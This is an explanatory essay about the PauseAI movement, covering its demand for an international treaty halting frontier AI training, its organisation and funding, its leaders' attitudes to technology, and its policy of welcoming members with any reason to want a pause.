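# PauseAI's claim to favour technology and its policy of welcoming every reason to pause AI

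## What is PauseAI, and what does it want paused?

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to stop companies from training ever more powerful AI systems until people know how to make them safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, Meindertsma put work on hold because the danger had become impossible to ignore. The movement now has national groups in more than fifteen countries, most of them in Europe, and relies mainly on volunteers.

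The idea of a pause had reached the wider public two months earlier through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its more than 31,000 signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped. Meindertsma opened a server on Discord, a chat platform, and began recruiting people who wanted governments to act. They held their first protest that May outside the Brussels lobbying office of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, two of PauseAI's leaders, acknowledge in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (about June 2026) that only a handful of people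 came.

### The demand

In its public statement, PauseAI asks governments everywhere to agree on an international treaty. Under the treaty, nobody could train "the most powerful general AI systems" until people had learned how to make such systems safe and how to keep democratic control over them. The statement has had its present wording since September 2025, when PauseAI removed the word "temporary".

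Most of the detail comes from an older proposal, which PauseAI (2024) published in October of that year. The group wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty, because a company or country that stops alone risks losing ground to those that carry on. The members would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the new agency's approval both to train a large model and to release one. Inspectors could look for secret training by tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and encouraging whistleblowers.

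PauseAI thinks such policing is feasible because so few companies make the hardware. That is why it targeted ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced AI chips. In *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, a newsletter from late 2025, PauseAI called a protest in Amsterdam to demand that ASML sell only to customers who commit to a moratorium.

PauseAI seems to have changed its position on whether a country should pause alone. In its 2024 proposal, it urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, without waiting for others. Da Rui and Fournes now describe the demand as a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause", partly to meet the objection that China would win if the West stopped. In its *FAQ*, the group answers that China would have to sign too, and that a government so attached to control has its own reasons to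 fear uncontrollable machines.

"The most powerful general AI systems" at a given time are what people in the field call frontier AI. A general system can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. PauseAI would not pause narrow systems, which do a single job such as looking for cancer in medical images. The group says that almost all existing AI would stay legal, and most future AI too.

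Where exactly the line would fall is harder to say. Under the 2024 proposal, developers could not train a general system that met any one of these tests unless they could guarantee its safety:

- It has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
- Its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

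OpenAI and its competitors have long since passed GPT-4, so products in daily use would now exceed that limit. PauseAI also suggested that the agency approve every training run above a certain size, such as one billion parameters. That is a thousandth of the size in the first test, so developers of many models that PauseAI did not want to ban would still have needed a permit. The current statement contains no model names or numbers, which keeps it from going out of date, but whoever drafts the treaty will have to set the threshold.

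The first condition for resuming is technical, a solution to the alignment problem. Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that a very capable AI system does what its makers intend. In its FAQ, PauseAI asks for "provably safe AI", which is a high bar. The group grants that the problem may have no solution and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems, so the pause could be permanent.

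The second condition, democratic control, is political and would still apply after researchers had met the first. PauseAI argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would give too much power to any single company or country. The standard for democratic control is fairly vague. In *Pause World*, Holly Elmore, who founded the separate American organisation PauseAI US, pictures oversight through a body like the United Nations, and considers even a treaty between the United States and China alone an improvement on the present race. The international agency in PauseAI's proposal could presumably judge whether a system is safe, but the proposal assigns nobody to judge whether the system is under democratic control.

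A long pause would also become harder to enforce, because training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. For that situation, the 2024 proposal would have governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting advances in computer hardware. Those measures would affect much more than the largest projects of a few companies.

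PauseAI justifies all this by pointing to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In its FAQ, some of which dates from the time of GPT-4, the group says that developers who keep going will at some point build a model that poses this risk, though the next models probably won't. It does not claim that existing models do. It cites surveys in which AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean was about 14% and the median 5%, which suggests that a very worried minority pulls the average up. PauseAI warns of selection bias in both groups, since people who fear AI are more likely to study its safety and people who expect good from it are more likely to build it.

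Da Rui and Fournes treat the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and they write that PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared. They chose a single demand because they think a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies.

### The organisation and its money

PauseAI leaves most policy drafting to other groups. Its leaders describe their job as building a constituency, meaning enough organised voters who care about AI catastrophe to make it politically viable for politicians to act on it. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

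PauseAI's volunteers hand out flyers, stage protests, write to their representatives and ask for meetings. Twelve national groups took part in a campaign around the 2026 AI summit in India, which produced thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. The German group has briefed more than forty members of the Bundestag. In 2025, the British group got sixty politicians to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. These figures come from PauseAI itself, and they measure its activity better than its influence.

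PauseAI Global coordinates the international work. It is a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, which dates from February 2024 and has charitable status, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information* page. Meindertsma chairs its unpaid board of three. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who joined in November 2023 and later led the French group, became chief executive in December 2025. Before then, a leadership team of around twenty people set the direction, with different members attending different meetings. A small paid team now sets the direction.

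The national chapters run their own campaigns and use the PauseAI name on terms that PauseAI Global set in a new charter in 2026. They differ a lot in strength. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, according to its head, Joseph Miller, who wrote that PauseAI Global could cover this only until the middle of 2026. After that, the UK chapter would have to raise its own money, as all chapters are expected to do under the new model.

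Elsewhere the work depends on volunteers working in their spare time, and small sums matter. In December 2025 PauseAI sought to raise €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month for a year.

PauseAI's membership is hard to determine. In September 2025 it counted just over 600 members, with chapters in thirteen countries. By June 2026 its leaders wrote of "thousands of supporters and volunteers", a looser category than members, and of about two hundred applications to volunteer each month. The group had no organised presence in Asia, an obvious gap because the treaty it wants needs China's signature.

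PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI Global, despite the similar name. It grew out of one person's organising, funded by a grant and private donations of roughly $400 to $10,000, as Elmore recounts in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. It is now an American non-profit with its own leadership and fundraising. In May 2026 a Future of Life Institute grant notice, *PauseAI US* (2026), recorded a recommended $200,000 for its work. On its fundraising page, PauseAI US asks for "a pause on frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed", which is close to PauseAI Global's demand but omits the second condition, about democratic control. In February 2026 PauseAI Global still listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. By June, da Rui and Fournes were stressing that PauseAI US was a distinct entity with a different approach, and the two organisations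 split publicly that year.

PauseAI's leaders say that all its work outside the United States from 2023 to mid-2026 cost less than $600,000. Fournes pointed out to a sceptical reader that the Future of Life Institute, which gave PauseAI a grant in 2025, spent $17 million in 2024 alone. In June 2026 PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October. Its leaders said they needed $300,000 a year to keep the executive team running, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to expand in every area. Fournes soon reported news of a donation that should fund two more months. He wrote that PauseAI would go back to being a volunteer-run network if the money ran out.

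Public interest then rose sharply. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and Fournes urged everyone working on AI safety to stop what they were doing and contact journalists and politicians.

PauseAI was still organising after October. On 21 November it held what it called its largest rally to date, with around 1,000 people, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, more cautiously reported in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* that hundreds of people walked from the BBC's London headquarters to Downing Street. It is unclear whether PauseAI Global has found lasting funding, and a good turnout is not evidence that it has, because a march costs little. On 25 November, *AI safety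 grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Vael Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field.

### AI safety and AI ethics campaigners

People who campaign about AI fall roughly into two camps, and PauseAI seeks support from both. AI safety campaigners, including PauseAI's founder and leaders, worry mainly about catastrophe from future, more powerful AI. AI ethics campaigners worry mainly about harm from AI already in use, such as bias, surveillance and lost work. One group in the second camp is Pull The Plug, a British organisation that co-organised a London march two weeks after PauseAI's November rally. Its sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists complaints about misinformation, invasions of privacy, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, but does not mention extinction. The camps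 often distrust each other. *Pause before you leap* (2026), a feature in the Indian magazine Shaastra, reports that some of PauseAI's detractors dismiss existential risk as paranoia and think that talk of it feeds the hype around AI. The two camps' concerns also need different remedies, since a halt to frontier training would not by itself shut down any existing surveillance system. But ethics campaigners are not necessarily hostile to technology. Simone Robutti of the Tech Workers Coalition, an international network that helps employees resist replacement by AI, told Shaastra that "we are not techno-pessimistic" and asked for technology under democratic accountability. The two sets of worries have also appeared together, as in the first footnote of the 2023 open letter, which lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a founding text for many critics of present-day AI, directly above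 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which did much to spread the fear of extinction.

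## In what sense is PauseAI in favour of technology?

PauseAI's FAQ includes the question "Aren't you just scared of changes and new technology?" The group answers that most people in PauseAI "consider themselves techno-optimists", meaning people who expect technology, on the whole, to make life better. It says that many of them work on AI or love gadgets, and that many were excited about what AI could do for humanity, which made it hard for them to accept that AI might be an existential risk. On its values page, PauseAI adds that "Using AI is ok" and that it does not want "purity spirals", in which members of a group keep outdoing each other in strictness, about being against AI.

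This falls short of calling the movement pro-technology. PauseAI does not use that phrase in its FAQ, on its values page, in its 2024 treaty proposal or in its *Core Positions*, a list of ten claims that every national chapter has to adopt. The ten claims are about how powerful AI is, how fast it is improving and how dangerous it could become, and none of them expresses a view of technology in general.

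PauseAI US also describes itself by its demand for a pause, on its fundraising page and in the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*. In the profile, Elmore asks for a pause until "representative oversight" is in place and development can continue safely. The most favourable statement about technology comes from *Pausing AI is Progress*, an essay by Elmore and Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US: "We are excited for new technological developments to make our lives better." They say this in passing, while arguing that new aeroplanes should be safe.

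Someone who calls PauseAI pro-technology could mean that its members like technology, that its policy would leave most technology alone, that the group uses AI itself, or that it wants to look friendly to technology. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a group whose members love gadgets could still demand a sweeping ban.

### What members and leaders think

PauseAI cites no survey for its claim about members, and it does not seem to have published one. The claim was plausible while the group was small. In *Should we pause AI development*, an April 2024 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Joep Meindertsma told host Spencer Greenberg that the largest protest so far had drawn perhaps twenty people. He said many of the protesters were AI engineers, software engineers or others with technical backgrounds. But he also said PauseAI was trying to attract a more varied crowd,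 and the more it has succeeded, the less reliable his description is as a guide to the present membership.

A more recent estimate comes from a founding director of PauseAI Australia, who commented on the strategy post that da Rui and Fournes published in mid-2026. The director guessed that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances, and saw a real risk that PauseAI could become simply "an anti-AI vehicle". This is one person's impression, probably of one country. It also concerns what worries people, not whether they like technology. An illustrator who resents image generators may be happy with other technologies. Still, the FAQ describes the typical member as an enthusiast whom the extinction argument won over against their own inclinations, which fits badly if half of the newcomers joined for some other reason.

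The leaders' views on technology are easier to establish, because they have talked about them, and they differ. Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, is a database engineer who co-founded Argu, an online platform for democratic decision-making, and was running a software firm, Ontola, at the time of the interview. Greenberg asked him what made AI different from electricity or the internet, which had also made thousands of other inventions possible. Meindertsma answered that people can build on those two, whereas AI could itself discover "entirely new branches" of technology and perhaps reach a deeper understanding of physics. He therefore has a very high opinion of what AI could do. On this view, AI is dangerous because of something unusual about it, so the case for pausing it does not extend to other inventions.

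Maxime Fournes has a similar background, with about ten years in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and some time in quantitative finance. In 2023, Fournes decided that the race to build superintelligence was the most urgent danger. Fournes objects to that race because companies are trying to build something they do not know how to control, and not because of any general theory of technology.

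Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, does have such a theory. Da Rui told Shaastra that technology is "not neutral by default", because people with resources and power develop it and it can reinforce their power. Da Rui thinks that markets are good at producing innovation but that nobody designed them to make it serve the public. One worry is that people who lose their jobs to AI may also lose their political influence, even if the state pays them a basic income. Da Rui accepts that AI can improve medicine, help scientists and ease drudgery, and says that PauseAI is not completely against it. But da Rui is criticising how societies develop technology generally, and the criticism would apply to a lot of AI that PauseAI has no plans to ban.

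The founder and the head of strategy differ partly in emphasis. Meindertsma also told Greenberg that before development resumes, people should agree on who will own and control the most powerful systems. But da Rui's remarks show that someone can help lead PauseAI without talking like a techno-optimist.

### What the proposal would ban

A better test of the movement's attitude is what would happen to particular systems if governments did as it asks. PauseAI's current statement sets no thresholds, so the test has to use the limits in its 2024 proposal, which apply to any general system whose developers cannot guarantee its safety.

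A program that looks for tumours in scans would be legal under PauseAI's proposals, which exempt narrow systems. However, the permit that PauseAI suggests for large training runs could apply to narrow systems too. Most programs that classify scans are much smaller than the billion parameters it has in mind, but a hospital consortium that wanted to train an unusually big one might need a permit. A general chatbot that could also read X-rays would not be exempt, so the pause could block its next version even if doctors found it useful.

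The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a stricter draft treaty. Under *Article IV* of that draft, developers could train without approval only below 10^22 operations, a thousandth of PauseAI's limit of 10^25. The treaty's executive council could make exceptions, by a two-thirds majority vote, for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Fewer developers would have to ask for an exception under PauseAI's higher limit.

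**Today's chatbots** are a harder case, because the proposal has one rule for training a model and another for releasing it. Companies have already trained these chatbots, and PauseAI, which promises to leave almost all existing AI legal, does not ask anyone to delete them. But under the release rule, a developer could deploy a model only after testing had shown that it had no dangerous capabilities, and PauseAI does not say whether this would apply to products already on sale. If it did, some of them might fail. Meindertsma pointed out in 2024 that people had jailbroken virtually every large language model, meaning they had got it to do things its developer had tried to prevent.

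If governments took the training rule literally, its GPT-4-level limit would now be a rollback. People could perhaps keep using their present chatbots, but no company could train a replacement of the same quality. The current statement fits the promise about existing AI much better, because "the most powerful" systems would presumably be the most powerful at the time of signing.

**An image generator** only makes pictures, so it is not a general system in PauseAI's sense, and the pause itself would probably not affect it. A large one might need a permit, for the same reason as a large medical model. But in a part of its proposal headed "Other measures that effectively slow down", PauseAI also asks governments to ban the training of AI of any size on copyrighted material. It says the ban would help with copyright problems, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence.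 Developers have typically trained image generators on huge collections of pictures from the internet, many of them under copyright, so they would have to start again with material they had the right to use.

In the same list, PauseAI proposes to hold the makers of AI models liable for crimes that other people commit with them, which would also apply to a small company with a small model. Neither this measure nor the copyright ban is part of the single demand that the movement now campaigns on, and it is unclear how firmly PauseAI still holds to them. But they are the clearest cases where the published proposal would affect technology that has nothing to do with the frontier, and many artists would want the copyright ban for its own sake.

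Under the pause, nobody could train a system stronger than today's best, whatever its purpose. A laboratory that wanted a more capable general model to look for new drugs would have to stop too. It could proceed only if it could guarantee that the model was safe, and Meindertsma admitted to Greenberg that he had "no idea how to build" a provably safe system and did not know exactly how to define one. PauseAI's *Core Positions* says it is very likely that researchers will not solve alignment within the next decade. By the movement's estimate, then, a pause that began now would probably last more than ten years.

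PauseAI's most far-reaching ideas about technology are limits on hardware and on the publication of training methods, to be considered when training becomes cheap. The hardware limits could extend to lithography, chip design, quantum computing and photonic chips, which compute with light. PauseAI suggests that states could ban the publication of training methods as they already ban illegal pornography. It does not demand any of these limits now, but they would make it much harder to say that the movement opposes only one kind of AI.

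Across the four cases, PauseAI's description of its policy is roughly accurate if one counts systems, because most AI models are small or narrow and the pause would not affect them. The description is much less reassuring to somebody who cares mainly about the few most capable models.

### Using AI, and not looking like Luddites

PauseAI's own use of AI is consistent with this position. It uses AI models to translate its website and help improve it technically, and a pause would not take existing models away. But PauseAI allows this for practical reasons. On its values page, it approves of using AI where that helps it achieve its goals, and also says that people should develop AI in a way that benefits humanity, "or not at all". A stricter rule would also have been awkward for a movement that recruits software engineers. PauseAI's use of AI therefore doesn't show that it is glad the technology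 was invented.

On the same page, PauseAI tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because outsiders often dismiss their concerns as crazy, and advises them to emphasise that many people in the group have technical backgrounds. This is a reason for some caution about the FAQ's description of techno-optimists in the group. The description may well be true, and PauseAI promises on the values page not to sugarcoat its message. But it is also what the group would want people to believe, and no survey supports it, so it is weak evidence about who the members are.

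By mid-2026 the concern about appearances had become part of the strategy. Da Rui and Fournes published a table of ways the movement could fail that includes "Luddite-coding". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, and their name is now an insult for people who dislike new technology. Da Rui and Fournes fear that the public will see PauseAI as opposed to technology or progress when it is trying to make AI safe. They would recognise the problem by press coverage that calls the group Luddites and by supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms. They think the damage would be reversible but slow to repair.

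To prevent it, they prescribe discipline in presenting a positive demand that offers a solution, and "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". The second warning sign shows that they are thinking about more than public relations, because if supporters really did come to dislike technology, the journalists who reported it would be right.

Da Rui and Fournes explain their place among other campaigners with a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American strategist of social movements. Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once, and that it tends to stall if one of the roles is empty or crowds out the others. They apply the roles to AI like this:

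- *Citizens* understand the problem and make it normal to be concerned about it. Scientists who warn about AI and people who explain it to the public belong here.
- *Reformers* work inside institutions, drafting policy and briefing politicians. Da Rui and Fournes give the examples of ControlAI and MIRI, two groups that develop proposals for governing frontier AI.
- *Rebels* force the issue onto the public agenda from the margins, through opposition and defiance.
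- *Change agents* organise ordinary citizens and gradually win over the majority. This is the role that PauseAI claims.

PauseAI expects most readers to see it as a rebel because it holds protests. It says that rebels protest to defy the establishment, whereas PauseAI protests to show politicians how many people care and how serious they are. It describes its protests as "mainstream-coded", meaning that an ordinary voter should be able to imagine taking part. PauseAI argues that a change agent mistaken for a rebel would lose its credibility and make it harder for anyone else to express concern about AI in public.

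It is odd, however, that their summary of Moyer defines rebels by their methods, while they identify the rebels in AI by their opinions, as "entities building on general anti-AI sentiment". A group could detest all AI and only collect signatures, or block the doors of a laboratory without objecting to technology in general. The founders of Stop AI, which has campaigned against OpenAI in San Francisco, had earlier been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore has said that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law, so that split was about tactics.

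Moyer's scheme also makes rebels hard to exclude, since a movement is supposed to need all four roles. Da Rui and Fournes accept this in principle and include radical activists among the groups whose work complements their own, but they want to keep their distance. They are wary of what they call the inflammatory and occasionally violence-infused ethos of the anti-AI world, and they say PauseAI will not ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence or undermine its longer-term aims.

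Keeping that distance is hard because complaints about present-day AI are also the easiest way to start a conversation. PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points*, a guide for spokespeople, advises them to avoid opening with science fiction and to begin with what people already see, such as AI that writes emails, generates images and replaces customer service workers, before turning to the far more powerful systems that companies are building. A 2026 campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job" used the same approach. PauseAI's web page on environmental damage also describes robots as "fantastically energy-hungry". A listener could easily conclude that PauseAI is against the chatbot on their phone.

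In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, an article for Fortune, Goldman (2026) calls both organisations "anti-AI groups". She was writing just after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when PauseAI had good reason to want a milder label. But Meindertsma had used a similar label himself, recalling in the 2024 interview that he had told a journalist the group's first demonstration would probably be "the first anti-AI protest in the world".

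### Is stopping the frontier the same as stopping technology?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain and has taught AI online to a very large audience, thinks an "anti-AI coalition" is trying to block progress. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng does not mention PauseAI, and says that people who sincerely fear extinction deserve respect for their honesty, however wrong they are. Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. Ng cites a large British study of such messages, in which the warning about extinction mostly failed and warnings about environmental damage and AI in warfare did better. Ng expects campaigners to switch to the messages that work.

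Ng argues that this could be harmful in the way the fear of nuclear power was. In Ng's account, oil companies spent years stirring up that fear, countries built fewer reactors as a result, and millions of people died early from the pollution of other energy sources. Ng wants governments to restrict harmful applications but leave developers free to improve the technology itself.

This charge of opportunism only partly fits PauseAI. The movement has asked for a pause since 2023, even when talk of extinction was unpopular, and its leaders plainly believe in the danger. But da Rui and Fournes describe worries about employment as an "accessible entry point" to a conversation about catastrophe, which is close to the practice Ng dislikes. They would presumably reply that the worry about jobs is sincere too.

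A more serious objection, whatever anybody's motives, is that a pause could give up a great deal. PauseAI tells its chapters that AI is "the most transformational technology of our time" and will soon matter more than the internet. Its founder thinks that AI could open up whole new fields of invention. If they are right, a halt at the frontier would give up more than a ban on almost any other technology, and keeping cancer scanners and last year's chatbots legal would make up for little of the loss. A person can like most technology and still oppose the most important invention of the age. Elmore and De Simone themselves accept that more intelligence means more solved problems, such as disease and ageing. If the pause lasted more than a decade, some people would die of illnesses that a better system might have helped to cure.

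Elmore and De Simone reply that their critics lump all technologies together, as if anybody who wants to stop one must dislike the rest. They also accuse their critics of hindsight bias, since people remember the inventions that turned out well and assume that the next one will too. They agree that technology has done "incalculable good". But they argue that every earlier technology has extended human brains and hands, whereas a superintelligence might have its own goals and be better than people at pursuing them. They consider nuclear weapons the closest existing comparison, and nobody thinks that supporters of nuclear disarmament oppose progress in general.

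They also dispute what progress is. They point out that when a door panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-air, the newness of the aircraft did not feel like progress. Passengers want safety above all, and achieving it takes time. The comparison is a good answer to people who equate progress with speed, but it describes the pause less well. Engineers know what a safe aeroplane is and inspectors can check for it, whereas PauseAI cannot yet say what would count as a safe superintelligence.

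Ng's alternative is to regulate what people do with AI and let its capabilities grow, but Meindertsma explained a difficulty with this to Greenberg. If an AI system became very good at finding unknown security holes in software, the people who maintain the software could use it to find and repair them. But repairs take weeks, and in the meantime attackers could use the same system to break in. A law against hacking would not remove that delay, so Meindertsma would prevent AI from gaining the capability until society is ready for it.

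Greenberg pointed out that a system that can find security holes at all can find them for either side, so the only provably safe version might be one that cannot find them. Meindertsma called this "a very good point" and allowed that perhaps a safe system should never have the ability. Defenders would then lose a valuable tool too. If PauseAI applied the same standard to every skill that can do both good and harm, it would rule out much of what makes a general system useful. Greenberg added that even a flashlight is not provably safe, because someone can hit another person with it. Meindertsma agreed that the standard has to be lower than a guarantee against all misuse, and suggested that it might be enough if the system could not escape human control. That standard would allow much more technology and leave most misuse to ordinary laws.

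Meindertsma's main defence of the pause is that it is reversible. Politicians can "press play again" whenever they decide to, whereas nobody can undo the arrival of a superhuman intelligence. This is a strong argument if the chance of losing control is substantial, because getting the benefits of the technology late is better than everyone dying before they can enjoy them. It is weaker if that chance is tiny, because the deaths that occur while people wait for those benefits are also irreversible.

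The pause's reversibility in practice also depends on the conditions for ending it, and Elmore and De Simone suggest demanding ones. They say that besides a solution to the alignment problem, the world might need trustworthy institutions, a plan for mass unemployment, broad consent, for example through a global referendum, and a cultural shift towards caring more about future generations. They reject the view that development should resume as soon as researchers are confident that a superintelligence won't kill everyone. They warn that even a well-behaved one could leave people "a domesticated species" if people came to rely on it for every important decision. A techno-optimist who supports a pause only because of the risk of extinction would disagree with them about when to resume development.

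Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that groups that want to eradicate technology by violence are clearly distinct from groups that call for regulation or a pause, but that the two are easy to confuse. Lubrano also said that anti-technology thinking treats technology as a single system whose parts all depend on one another, and that for many people AI has come to stand for everything they fear about technology. PauseAI instead judges technologies one at a time, accepts nearly all of them and objects to one.

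PauseAI is not extremist by Lubrano's distinction, but that does not settle whether it favours technology, because people can campaign peacefully for regulation and still dislike most of what they want to regulate. Lubrano also views the Luddites more favourably than da Rui and Fournes do. In Lubrano's account they "were not against technology", only against its unchecked introduction while it was disrupting their lives, and they turned to violence after nobody had listened. Apart from the violence, this is close to what PauseAI believes about frontier AI. But few newspaper readers know this version of the Luddites, so PauseAI still has good reason to avoid the name.

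## Who may join PauseAI, and what must they agree to?

PauseAI does not test people's opinions on technology or extinction before letting them join. According to its page on growth strategy, new members fill in an online form with a couple of questions, such as where they are from and how they can help. Members should all want to pause AI development, but their reasons may differ, and can include extinction, cybersecurity or the effect of AI on democracy. PauseAI calls this "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires" on its values page. Political organisers call this kind of policy a big tent.

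An illustrator who thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense can join if she wants the AI companies to stop. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, but would rather work on alignment than stop the companies, has no obvious place in the movement. It is less clear how the rule applies to people who want more than a pause. Someone who wants to ban every chatbot and image generator presumably also wants to halt frontier AI, so the rule does not keep them out.

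PauseAI has also worded the shared desire for a pause in more than one way. Its public statement makes safety and democratic control the conditions for ending the pause. In its federation charter of 26 March, PauseAI (2026) asks for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place", so that legislation has time to catch up. Governments could agree on standards long before anyone solves alignment. A member who joined to get AI regulated might therefore want to end the pause years before others do.

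"Anyone can contribute", another of PauseAI's values, is about work more than belief. PauseAI thinks many AI safety organisations rely entirely on paid staff and have nothing for volunteers to do. On its sign-up page, PauseAI appeals to scientists, parents, students, workers and community leaders. It suggests tasks for people who can spare five minutes, such as sharing posts, and for people who can give five days a week.

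PauseAI also wants "No partisan politics". It argues that people are tribal and bundle their opinions into left and right, so if one side adopted the pause, many on the other would reject it. PauseAI says that AI safety is not very partisan yet, and asks members not to let their other political views distract them. Da Rui and Fournes add that the movement has to reach critical mass within two or three years, which they think requires "a broad church". They choose language and allies that people across the mainstream political spectrum can accept, and the panellists at their conference in the European Parliament came from four political families.

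This is harder when recruiting from other causes. In its guide for local organisers, PauseAI recommends approaching environmental groups and labour organisations, among others. Its sample letter to a climate group compares AI companies to the fossil-fuel companies that have undermined efforts to cut emissions. Climate campaigners may well like the comparison, but a conservative volunteer might question whether it follows the rule about politics.

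### Elmore's case for a big tent

On 11 November 2024, Holly Elmore opened a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She was raising money for PauseAI US (2024), which had only enough to operate until the end of that year. One reader was "highly skeptical" about extinction but worried about misinformation, plagiarism, job loss, harm to the climate and worsening online services. The reader asked how Elmore planned to appeal to people with those views.

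Her answer is the fullest defence of the big tent by any of the movement's leaders. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who are playing with something powerful that they do not understand should stop until they do. That is sensible whichever outcome one fears most.
2. A great many things could go wrong with AI, including some that nobody can predict. Most remedies deal with one set of risks, whereas a pause is "one of the only general solutions".
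3. AI ethics campaigners and people who fear extinction would both benefit if companies stopped making more powerful models for now. They therefore do not have to compete, and nobody has to choose between the near term and the long term.
4. An organisation that asks for a pause can therefore admit everyone who wants one, "for whatever reason they may have".

Elmore then described who was already in the PauseAI US community. She mentioned artists concerned about copyright abuse and losing their jobs, and members of SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and broadcasters, who mainly want protection for their digital identity and reliable records of where a recording came from. She also listed diplomats concerned about equality between rich and poor countries, climate activists, and campaigners against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). Others feared that runaway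 AI progress would leave people with no meaningful control over their lives.

Elmore's main fear is extinction, and she said the same was true of most leaders across the PauseAI organisations. She is also very concerned about digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have feelings, and thinks a pause is the only safe next step for the sake of such systems. So PauseAI US could include both people who regard AI as a plagiarism machine and people who worry about its welfare.

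She gave no numbers and was appealing for donations, so her list is better evidence of whom she wanted to welcome than of how many had joined.

The argument from ignorance works best for dangers that nobody yet understands, but many of the people on Elmore's list have complaints about things that are already understood quite well. An artist whose pictures a company has copied can object without knowing what the company's next model might do. To persuade the artist, Elmore has to rely on her claim that a pause would help with every concern, and she does not go through the concerns one by one.

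### What a halt would change for each concern

If governments stopped all frontier training tomorrow and did nothing else, almost all existing AI would stay legal and in use. The pause would address some concerns about AI much more than others.

**Extinction** is the concern a halt would address most directly. If the danger lies in future models, as PauseAI believes, a halt that everyone obeyed would hold it off until the halt ended or training became cheap enough for people to evade the rules.

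A pause would stop companies from copying books and pictures to train new frontier models, which would help novelists concerned about **copyright** somewhat. But the companies could keep selling models already trained on those novelists' work, and would owe them no more money than they do now. Smaller companies could also keep training image generators on other people's pictures. Illustrators would gain much more from the separate copyright ban that PauseAI proposed in 2024.

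A pause would limit **job loss** mainly for workers whose jobs are still safe, because it would prevent new models from taking over work that today's cannot do. In its *Core Positions*, PauseAI says that the pace of progress makes job displacement worse, which is plausible, since people need time to retrain. But employers could spend years finding new uses for the AI they already have, and a pause would do very little for people who are angry because they have already lost their jobs. A translator who has lost her clients to a chatbot would not get them back, because the chatbot would still be there.

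Data centres' water use is a local problem. Many use water to cool their machines, whether they are training new models or running old ones. A halt would end the biggest training runs and remove one reason to build more data centres, but it would not close existing ones, and their owners could use the spare chips to serve existing models to more customers. People who fear for their town's water supply would do better with a legal limit on how much a data centre may take.

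The letter to climate groups in PauseAI's local guide has a similar gap. It mentions the vast energy that training runs require, often from fossil fuels, but not the energy used to run the finished models. Not all PauseAI volunteers make this pitch. The PauseAI Australia director who warned da Rui and Fournes about becoming "an anti-AI vehicle" also wrote that when somebody raises data centres, the group tries to stick to facts and always brings the conversation back to extinction.

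A pause would affect deepfakes least. People already make them with existing tools, many of which produce only pictures, video or voices and would fall outside the pause. A pause might prevent some future general model from making more convincing fakes, but it wouldn't help an actor whose face is already in one. Performers need laws about consent and a way to trace where a recording came from. PauseAI's liability proposal could help, but that too is separate from the pause.

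So Elmore is right that a pause would help somewhat with most of these concerns, mainly by stopping the problems from getting worse. She also makes the stronger claim that the pause accommodates all of them "without conflict". This is true in the sense that a frontier halt would not make any of the five problems much worse, but it is less obviously true for the diplomats on her list. A halt might give poorer countries time to catch up, or it might leave today's best models with the few companies that have them.

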